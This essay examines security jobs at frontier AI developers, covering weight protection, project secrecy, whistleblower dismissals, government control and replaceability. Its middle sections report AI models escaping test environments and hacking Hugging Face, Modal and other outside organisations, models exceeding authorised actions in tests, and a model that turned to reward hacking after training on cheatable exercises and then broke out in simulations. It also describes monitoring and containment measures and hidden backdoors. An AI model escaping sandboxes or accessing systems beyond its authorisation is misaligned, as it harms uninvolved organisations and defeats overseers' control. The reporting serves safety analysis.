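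If weight security means that only the developer can examine a model's weights, independent researchers cannot search them for signs of a hidden loyalty. The developer can reduce this problem by letting auditors study the model on the company's secure systems. Security staff would also be needed to set up that access.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has also become interested in this problem. The 39 projects he wants people to take on in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* include security measures against secret loyalties and backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). These measures don't depend on the model's owner having good values, and could be most useful when the owner has bad ones, as long as the owner can't switch them off.

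### Keeping the models themselves secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks developers will be tempted to hide the existence of the first AGI, as well as its weights. They would fear that disclosure would anger the public, spur competitors to move faster and prompt government intervention. AI would also make the secret easier to keep, because a project that automates its research needs fewer people. He contrasts this with Dragonfly and Maven, two Google projects that were secret until employees learned of them and protested.

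Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They might have to decide whether the AI should obey the company or the government when the two disagree, or whether to accept a weaker model because its reasoning is easier to monitor. Kokotajlo expects such a group would probably end up with an AI that has bad aims but believe it is safe. If the AI really were safe, the group could tell it to help them take over the government.

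He thinks the company would tell the White House early on, out of self-interest. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already helping to keep the technology from China would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

The Manhattan Project is his main historical example. Its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Such secrecy can fail to stop a capable foreign state and still keep the people who are supposed to supervise a project from learning about it. This is perhaps the best reason to treat secrecy about a model's existence differently from weight security. Spies can steal a description of a model far more easily than its weights, so hiding the model's existence may achieve little except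 to keep the public uninformed.

Some readers doubted that publicity would solve the problem. One argued that whoever chooses the AI's goals has all the power, and that there is no reliable way to combine humanity's wishes into a set of goals. If the developer tried to consult the public, this reader added, the government could step in and control the process. Kokotajlo accepts that a small group would still make the decisions, but he hopes that many more people could criticise them and that nobody could prepare to seize power without being noticed.

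Security staff would be closely involved in keeping any such secret. One choice Kokotajlo says leaders would face is whether to let the security team use AI to monitor the network and work out which employees might be leaking. But a spy and a whistleblower may be hard to tell apart, because both open documents they don't normally need, copy some of them and contact people outside the company.

An invented example shows how few of the people flagged by a monitoring system might be spies. A company has 5,000 employees, of whom five are spies and 20 are telling journalists or safety groups about their concerns. The system flags 80% of both groups and 1% of everybody else, which comes to four spies, 16 people with concerns and about 50 who have done nothing unusual. Only 6% of those flagged are spies, so the effect of the monitoring depends heavily on what the insider-risk team does next and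 on who tells it which leaks to pursue.

### Staff who talk to outsiders

OpenAI has twice dismissed researchers in disputes over what they told outsiders. The first case was Aschenbrenner's, in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had formally warned him for sending board members a memo that called its security inadequate against foreign spies. He said the leak for which OpenAI later dismissed him was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

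The more recent case began around the start of October 2026, when the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact while it investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Balesni had helped with the investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

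OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that all three fired employees had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

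The researchers give a different account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still changing during it, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported herself within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Korbak said publicly that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and did not say which of his messages to METR had broken the rules.

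Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A security team has good reason to protect that, since an attacker could use it to plan a break-in. But the company has most of the evidence and decides how much to publish. The three researchers warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts because nobody knows what is allowed. If so, the dismissals could weaken outside scrutiny even if each was justified.

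The law gives such employees limited protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to the press or private groups. He thinks disclosures to outside safety organisations probably shouldn't be protected, but said that this alone did not make the dismissals right. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand answers.

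California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, similarly protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include some security staff. If they see a serious danger, they can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

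This leaves a gap when the government is involved in the secrecy. If Kokotajlo is right that the White House would help to keep an AGI project secret, reporting the project to a federal authority may not be safe. Reporting it to the state attorney general might be, unless the federal government has classified the information. An insider-risk team could narrow the gap by refusing to search for the source of a protected report, or widen it by treating every contact with the attorney general's office as a possible leak.

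### Security as a route to government control

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't keep out the most determined states without government help. He cites a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made doing so its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

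This help would give the government a lot of control over researchers. Aschenbrenner argues that only the government can vet employees intensely and threaten to imprison them for leaks. Researchers would work in sealed rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with much less freedom to leave. The National Security Agency would regularly test the defences. Aschenbrenner accepts all this as necessary to keep superintelligence from China. But by controlling clearances, the government would also control who can work on the most powerful AI, and it could use this power to remove people who object to its plans.

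Government help need not go this far. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the government could set high security standards and leave companies to meet them, or work with several companies through defence contracts. One of their readers expected officials to take control more informally, by asking a developer to tell them about important decisions so that the government would not need to take over.

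In 2026 the American government showed that it could control a developer without running its security. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

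The government already had legal powers over the models and used them, which weakens the idea that people could prevent government control by refusing to do security work. Government control can also be a useful check on a company. A chief executive with an AI secretly loyal to them would find it harder to seize power if the state could order the company to switch the model off.

The danger is greatest when the company and the government can no longer check each other. A developer that depends on the government for its defences is less free to refuse a request to use its models against political opponents. The government, in turn, may come to depend on the developer's AI for its own security. If their dealings are also secret, neither legislators nor the public can tell which is in charge.

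### Secret weights, public capabilities

Kokotajlo, who used to think openness about AGI would be harmful, now proposes a compromise. Developers would keep the weights from terrorists but tell the public what their best internal models can do. In the version on the AI Futures Project's list of recommendations, a developer would publish the models' test results once they pass certain thresholds, along with an updated explanation of why it believes the models are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers could send questions to every model it uses internally, under heavy monitoring. Employees could criticise the safety arguments in public without asking for approval.

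Commenters objected that the test results would show rivals which research is promising and help them attract investors, and that rivals could use the researchers' access for distillation. One also worried that if the companies with the best security are also the most careful about safety, forcing everyone to share information might help reckless companies catch up. Others replied that 10,000 researchers with limited access would reveal fairly little, and that people with help from AI could review perhaps 0.1% of the conversations. Kokotajlo accepts that openness has downsides but thinks they are smaller than leaders will claim, since China's government will probably know most of the information already.

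Davidson and Hadshar want to limit how far ahead the leading developer can get. They suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it cannot keep all the benefits to itself. They also suggest making it sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Selling weights would give thieves more places to attack, so every buyer would need good security too, although the buyers' copies would be of weaker models than the leader's best.

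If there were a single AI project, Davidson and Hadshar would limit it to initial training and safety tests. More than five private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them, so one well-guarded site would supply many sellers. The project could not charge monopoly prices or pay for political lobbying. The weak point is enforcement, because a project with the world's best AI might ignore these limits. They consider competition more reliable, since a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive.

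A more immediate step is to let independent evaluators work inside the developers. Nolan reports that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, which critics thought was too little. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators check its safety practices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify limiting this access, although the company says it remains committed to it.

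For security purposes, evaluators with such access are insiders. Someone has to vet them, decide which systems they can reach, and make sure they can study a model without being able to copy it. Security staff can give evaluators what they need within days, or they can cite the risk of a leak whenever an evaluator asks for anything that could embarrass the company. They can also publish the rules, so that employees know before talking to an evaluator what the company will treat as a leak.

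## Do security jobs spread the ability to attack?

Security staff learn how attackers break into computers so that they can stop them. Anyone who trains for such a job therefore gains skills that can also do harm, which the 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours leaves out of its list of downsides. The harm could come about in several ways:

- A former employee uses the skills for a state hacking unit, a company that sells intrusion tools, or a criminal gang.
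- An employee helps to build or test AI models that are good at hacking.
- A former employee reveals or exploits the developer's weak points.

### What defenders learn about attacking

Defenders can't fix every flaw at once, so they have to work out which ones an attacker would use. 80,000 Hours says thinking like an attacker takes time and practice to learn, and advises organisations to hire people who already do it. It also values experience in red-teaming and national security, because people from national security know what states can do.

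How much of this carries over to real attacks depends on the job. Most of the defensive roles Bloomfield describes involve reviewing how systems are set up, managing accounts and persuading colleagues to accept extra steps. Somebody who does this for years learns which mistakes companies make, which would be useful to an attacker, but experience with persuasion and paperwork would not help. Red teamers practise breaking into real systems, so their skills carry over most directly. But they have their employer's permission and rarely need to stay hidden for months from a victim who would report them to the police.

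The best evidence on the overlap comes from the American military. *Cyber Power Potential of the Army's Reserve Component* (Porche, O'Connell et al., 2017) examined the knowledge and skills that US Cyber Command required for many roles in its Cyber Mission Force, which carries out its operations. It found that people could learn most, but not all, of these skills through civilian jobs and courses, but that civilian training alone would not fully prepare somebody for most of the roles. A chapter published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank, argues that civilians could fill nearly all of these roles because the underlying technology is the same. Both sources may overstate how much civilian experience carries over to attacking, since Cyber Command also defends networks.

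Some people do both kinds of work at once. Porche and colleagues note that many American reservists work at leading technology companies, and that this arguably keeps their skills more current than those of full-time soldiers who seldom practise. A reservist with a security job at an AI developer could be useful to a military hacking unit without changing careers.

### Taking the skills elsewhere

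People seem to move mainly from government agencies to companies. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *How Alumni Engagement Can Help America's Cyber Agencies Address Talent Gaps* estimates that more than 10,000 people have left the NSA, Cyber Command and the cybersecurity agency CISA without retiring. It predicts that the number will grow because the agencies are hiring more people and new staff leave sooner. RAND reported that Army leaders worried about losing their cyber specialists to better-paid civilian jobs, and Lospinoso (2018) described the pay gaps as "staggering".

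These sources don't include counts of people who leave AI developers for offensive work, but pay makes it likely that fewer people move in that direction. Anthropic has offered security engineers more than $400,000 a year. Few government agencies could match that, though a company that sells intrusion tools might.

Moves from government to companies can still encourage offensive work. Defense One (2023) argued that demand for former NSA employees makes the agency a more attractive employer, since applicants may expect a few years there to help their careers. An AI developer that hires a former state hacker gains a defender who knows how states attack, but also gives graduates a slightly better reason to become state hackers.

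Career advice has steered people toward agencies that carry out attacks. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training on a top security team at a company such as Google, or maybe at the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. Both agencies break into foreign systems as well as protecting their own country's. Bloomfield also recommended national security agencies, for the experience and because the work there may do good.

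Someone who follows this advice could spend years helping a state carry out cyberattacks before protecting any AI model. The Cipher Brief says that some of the NSA's development programmes for new staff last up to three years. Whether those years do good or harm depends on whom the agency targets, which an applicant can learn little about beforehand. The person may also decide to stay at the agency rather than move to an AI developer.

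For people who train in industry, the effect on the world's supply of hackers is probably tiny. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that demand in 2019 was for 3 to 15 security experts focused on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, and thought it plausible that demand would exceed 75 within ten years. By comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 16,000 openings a year for information security analysts, according to the security site Penligent. Public figures for the security staff of AI developers are hard to find. Even if AI developers employed 1,000 security staff and a tenth left every year, those 100 people would equal about 0.6% of annual openings in the US alone. Most would presumably take other defensive jobs.

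A state or gang that wants hackers can already recruit from a very large pool. One more trained person makes little difference unless they have a rare skill, such as knowing how to attack AI chips or the systems that run large models. Hardware specialists are perhaps the main exception, since 80,000 Hours lists hardware among the areas where the field's staff shortages are worst.

### Knowing the employer's weak points

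Unlike general hacking skills, knowledge of one developer's defences is scarce. An engineer who leaves may remember which alerts the team ignores, which old systems nobody has replaced and who can approve an exception. A foreign intelligence service might pay a lot for this information, or threaten the engineer's family to get it. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that they were particularly cautious about hiring anyone who would learn the vulnerabilities of sensitive systems.

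A recent case shows how much one person can give away. Peter Williams was a general manager at an American defence contractor that made hacking tools. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he stole software over three years and sold it to a Russian broker. The software included at least eight components for breaking into systems, which the contractor had meant to sell only to the American government and selected allies. According to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, prosecutors said he sold the secrets for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices.

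Williams sold finished tools, which a buyer could use without his skills. Most security staff at an AI developer have nothing similar to sell. Red teamers may, because they write programs to attack their employer's systems and keep lists of unfixed flaws.

An invented example shows when this risk could outweigh the benefit of the job. Suppose an engineer's work lowers the chance of model theft by 0.5 percentage points, but the chance rises by 20 points if the engineer betrays the company. With a 1% chance of betrayal, the expected harm is 0.2 points, which is less than the benefit. With a 3% chance, it is 0.6 points, and the company would be safer leaving the post empty.

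But companies seldom leave such posts empty. If the next candidate would do the work equally well but has a 3% chance of betraying the company, hiring someone with a 1% chance instead makes theft 0.4 percentage points less likely. So this risk favors taking the job if a person is harder to bribe or threaten than their replacement, and counts against it only if they are easier.

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun that April, in which Anthropic retired old systems, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. The company also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anybody who left before these changes now knows much less about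 how to get in, but the 150 engineers may have learned a lot about the company's defences before returning to other work.

### AI models that can hack

A trained hacker can work for only a few employers at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model. Someone who makes models better at hacking may therefore spread the ability to attack much further than someone who only learns to hack.

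In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from general release and gave it first to organisations that could use it for defence. These included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

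In May, an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model in an earlier version.

Fixing them was slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some fixes, but accepted that the problem was real.

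Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised the company for withholding details and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. That denial is hard to reconcile with outside tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Schneier's criticisms about the repairs and the data were better supported. After five months, the security company VulnCheck also found discrepancies in what Anthropic had published, although it called such AI tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws.

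Whether a model like Mythos helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly people repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic estimated that its scans had turned up nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. As a hypothetical example, suppose maintainers can repair 500 a month and attackers get an equally good model after four months. About 1,900 flaws would still be open. At 1,000 a month, maintainers would finish just in time. A security engineer who helps with repairs may therefore do more good than one who helps a model find more flaws. Anthropic later said it would steadily shift its support toward repairs.

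Holding a model back gives defenders little time. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos about eight weeks after announcing the model. That version had safeguards against misuse, but Anthropic had warned in May that many companies would soon have equally capable models. OpenAI said in August that open-source models would soon catch up too.

Security staff probably contributed little to Mythos's hacking abilities, which Anthropic attributes to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If Anthropic is right, improving a model's coding also improves its hacking, and a company with no security specialists would get much the same result.

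However, specialists can add to these abilities by writing hacking exercises for models to train on. Tests are harder to classify. Anthropic supported two public ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so that researchers could track how well models exploit flaws. The results help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs before release, but they also show which attacks the model can't yet manage, and a developer could use that to make it better at them.

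### Tests that reached real companies

Testing a model's hacking ability can do harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the break-in at Hugging Face had begun when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and also compromised a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected. OpenAI was running the tests itself, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and a research model it had never released was mainly responsible.

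The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic did not name the three organisations but said one was a security company. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

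All three of Anthropic's incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that Irregular had told it about a similar incident with OpenAI's models. Both companies' models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. One supplier's error therefore affected two frontier developers and several organisations that had never agreed to take part.

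The UK's AI Security Institute also identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised during tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Two involved an OpenAI model, and Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Both developers then changed how they test. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a system that stops a test and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. Outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed before each test, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it throughout.

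OpenAI paused some training, isolated its test systems more strictly and tightened access to model weights. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Better security work could have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests, and the company calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related problem in early July did not understand how serious those signs were. Anthropic said that it or Irregular could have checked the internet connections and read the test records more carefully.

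Hacking ability was only part of the cause, since the models also had to be willing to use it on real targets. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. The model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The people who design a developer's training may therefore have more influence over such incidents than those who test for hacking.

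### Which jobs could do more harm than good

AI is making hacking skills less scarce, so each trained person matters less, because a gang that can use a capable model has less need to recruit an experienced hacker. Work on the models themselves, however, matters more. The usual defence of security training is that plenty of people can already hack, but this is much less reassuring when applied to a model that can do what very few people can.

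Someone who designs hacking exercises to make a model more capable could do more harm than good, even if the developer intends the model for defenders. The risk is greatest if attackers get the improved model before people have repaired the flaws it can find. Without that person, the developer might have produced an equally good model a month later, but a month matters when maintainers are still working through thousands of reports. The same job could be very valuable if the developer gives defenders a long head start and pays for repairs.

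Testing models for hacking ability is easier to justify, because a developer that skips the tests may release a dangerous model without knowing it. But a careless tester can cause a break-in at a company that has nothing to do with AI. Before accepting the job, an applicant should ask who checks that the test environment is sealed and whether the tester can stop a run without a manager's approval.

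In most infrastructure, detection and physical security jobs, the spread of offensive skills probably does too little harm to outweigh the job's benefits. That harm could outweigh them for someone who first spends several years at a state hacking agency whose work they would not otherwise support.

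## What does one more security hire change at the company?

One new employee changes a developer's security only a little, and how much depends on who would otherwise have done the work. Whether the change is good depends partly on whether better security speeds up or slows down the developer's progress toward powerful AI.

### Who would do the job otherwise?

Frontier developers would employ security staff even if nobody there worried about catastrophes, because a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is worth guarding for commercial reasons alone. If someone turns down a security job at one of these companies, the company will therefore usually hire a slightly worse candidate, and will seldom leave the job unfilled. Career advisers use the term "replaceability" for the degree to which someone else would have done the same work.

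Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on security at Anthropic. In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. One more person would have enlarged the team by half in 2022, but by perhaps 3% in 2024.

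The table uses an invented example of a three-year job to show how much more work the company gets if a person accepts the job than if they decline it.

| If the person declines | Work added by accepting | Share of the three years |
|---|---|---|
| The company immediately hires someone 95% as good | 1.8 months | 5% |
| The company searches for six months, then hires someone 90% as good | 9 months | 25% |
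| The company never fills the post | 36 months | 100% |

The table leaves out the work the runner-up does elsewhere and the work the new hire gives up. The runner-up may take a security job at another developer, perhaps one with weaker defences, in which case the world still gets most of the benefit of their work. The work the new hire gives up might have been just as useful as the security job.

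### Is there still a shortage?

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. The search had still not succeeded when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about it in 2019. Senior security professionals had told them that it was a "seller's market", in which good candidates could choose between jobs running large teams at well-known companies, with pay in six or seven figures. The role at Open Philanthropy did not match any standard job title and would have done little for a security expert's career. Open Philanthropy's staff also knew too little about security to judge applicants well.

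Most of these problems don't apply to today's frontier developers, which can offer high pay, prestige and an experienced team. The failed search is good evidence that experts were scarce in 2018, but weak evidence that a post at Anthropic or OpenAI would go unfilled now.

Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that demand for security experts in roles focused on global catastrophic risks would more likely than not exceed 25 people by 2029. Anthropic's team alone may have been larger than that within five years, though the comparison is loose because much of its work would have been ordinary company security. Demand seems to have grown at least as fast as they expected. But the number of candidates has grown too. Ladish said many more people had been asking him and 80,000 Hours about the field, and about 100 had come to an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

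Developers have advertised many well-paid security jobs, which suggests that good candidates are still hard to find. But the advertisements don't show how long a post stays open or how good the second-best candidate is. Experienced people are probably the scarce ones, and 80,000 Hours now aims its advice mainly at them and at people who can catch up quickly. A newcomer competes with many other able newcomers and is easy to replace, while a specialist in defending AI hardware against states may have no close substitute.

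Companies can also find security workers without hiring anyone, as Anthropic did when it temporarily moved product engineers to security and related work. OpenAI wants AI models to do more of the work, and expects them to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It has already had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

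If models take over routine security work, an extra junior engineer will add less. Somebody will still have to decide what to protect and check the models' work in case one of them is the attacker. This should make experienced people harder to replace for a while, although how long is hard to predict.

A person who took the job out of concern about catastrophic risks might also do it differently. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected such people to focus more on defending against states and on problems specific to very advanced AI. They also hoped that a member of the security team could get the developer to do more about accidents as well as misuse. These differences could matter more than a small advantage in skill. But an engineer whose manager assigns every task will probably do much the same work as the runner-up would have.

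### Protection that companies won't pay for

Commercial motives lead a company to buy some protection, but perhaps much less than the world needs. Ladish thinks these motives may be enough to reach SL3, and at some companies even SL4. He doubts they will ever be enough for SL5, which he guesses would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget.

A company has to pay for its own security, but other people would suffer much of the harm if a state stole its model. Suppose a new defence costs $200 million and reduces the chance of such a theft by one percentage point. If the theft would cost the company $5 billion and everybody else $100 billion, the defence saves the company $50 million on average and the world as a whole $1.05 billion, so the company would lose money on a defence that is well worth its price to the world.

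Competition makes this worse. A developer that spends a third of its budget on security has less to spend on research and may fall behind. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons" and expects that even if a few companies paid for strong security, others would not. A thief could then steal from a company that had not.

Companies also have less reason to prevent a theft of their model weights if nobody will discover it, because they won't face angry customers or regulators. Ladish says that victims never detect most attacks by states, citing as evidence that most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appear in public reports of break-ins.

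Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes much the same problem from a developer's side. It recommends security at roughly SL4 for any developer whose AI can replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. But Anthropic doesn't commit to following its recommendations for the industry if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic does promise "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and reports that it had started them by April (Anthropic, 2026).

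A strong motive to protect information isn't always enough, either. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, but Chinese hackers still stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure suppliers and working their way from there to other companies. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$, which Ladish describes as not far from a group of teenagers, got into the chip maker Nvidia by tricking people and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. The Nvidia breach suggests that even rich technology companies neglect basic defences, so a competent person can sometimes prevent a serious theft without any of the expensive measures in SL5.

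How replaceable a security hire is depends partly on whether the company already wants a given defence. If it wants the defence for commercial reasons, it will find someone to build it. If it doesn't, an employee who gets the defence built anyway deserves most of the credit, because the runner-up for the job probably wouldn't have done so. But no employee can make up for a missing third of the budget, and a company that doesn't want SL5 will give new staff other work.

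An engineer may achieve more by making strong security cheaper. If the defence in the example cost $40 million, the company would save more than it spent and would buy it without persuasion. Other developers could also adopt the engineer's method.

Ladish concludes that SL5 will need heavy government involvement. A private red team can't legally plant spies or threaten employees, so only a state's hackers can test a defence the way another state would attack it. He also worries about governments gaining a monopoly on powerful AI, and wants a partnership in which companies contribute most of the defensive expertise. If governments required SL5, every developer would need the same few specialists at once, and those specialists would become much harder to replace.

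### How strict security slows research

Researchers work faster when they can use the newest model freely, install any tool they like and discuss their results with anyone in the company. Strict security limits all of this. Researchers have to wait for someone to approve an experiment or unlock an account frozen by a false alarm, and they see fewer results from other teams. If the newest model might be untrustworthy, they also can't save time by letting it work freely on their own code.

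Replacing outside software is also slow. A developer that writes its own version of every tool needs many more engineers, each of whom could plant a flaw. The new tools may be less secure at first, because fewer people have used them and found the bugs.

The security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 show where some of the delays would come from. To get temporary access to model weights, staff would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get another employee's approval. Computers would run only approved software, and the security team would review changes to infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to give researchers good tools that don't require direct access to the weights, which would remove some of the inconvenience.

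Tighter security may hamper safety research more than other research. Much of safety research consists of experiments on the most capable model available, such as trying a new kind of safety training or looking for ways the model could escape its monitors. Safety researchers therefore want many people to have access to the models that security staff most want to isolate. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can produce large files that reveal a lot about the weights, so a strict limit on outgoing data may rule out some experiments.

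Even if security slows safety research more than other research by default, a developer can give safety research priority. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many tasks were still on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment work first. Security staff can help by getting the new systems for that work ready sooner.

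A security engineer who introduces a small daily delay might slow their employer more than they could ever speed it up. For example, a new login procedure that takes each researcher five minutes of an eight-hour day uses about 1% of their working time, or about 1.3 days over a project of 125 working days. Human working time will matter less, though, as AI models do more of the research.

Delays to the models themselves will then matter more. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. If the supply of computing power is fixed, the company can run about 17% less of the monitored work. An engineer who cut the overhead to 15% without weakening the monitoring would let the company run about 4% more of that work.

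A good security engineer may speed up a company compared with a bad one, even if both slow it down compared with having no security. Anthropic's Security Labs post, in which an engineer measures how much isolation slows researchers, is partly an attempt to find ways to reduce that slowdown. Reducing it helps both safety research and work on more powerful models.

### How security can bring a model forward

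Several developers have published frameworks that make security a condition for building or releasing more dangerous models. A company that keeps to its framework has to wait until it is secure enough, so a security engineer who helps it meet the condition lets it build or release those models sooner.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, the company may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. When a model under development reaches Critical, the company also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reaching High in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement triggers security controls.

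OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or protecting it better. The company's top leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The rule for Critical models delayed a major project in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, was Critical at hacking. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test systems, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and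 limits on the model's network access.

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models had hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this run restarted on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after its first warning.

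Later in September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its defences and resumed training on October 1.

During these pauses, faster security work could quite directly bring forward more powerful models. Most of that work aimed to contain the company's own models rather than keep thieves out, but the same teams and systems often do both. Encrypting the weights also protects them from thieves.

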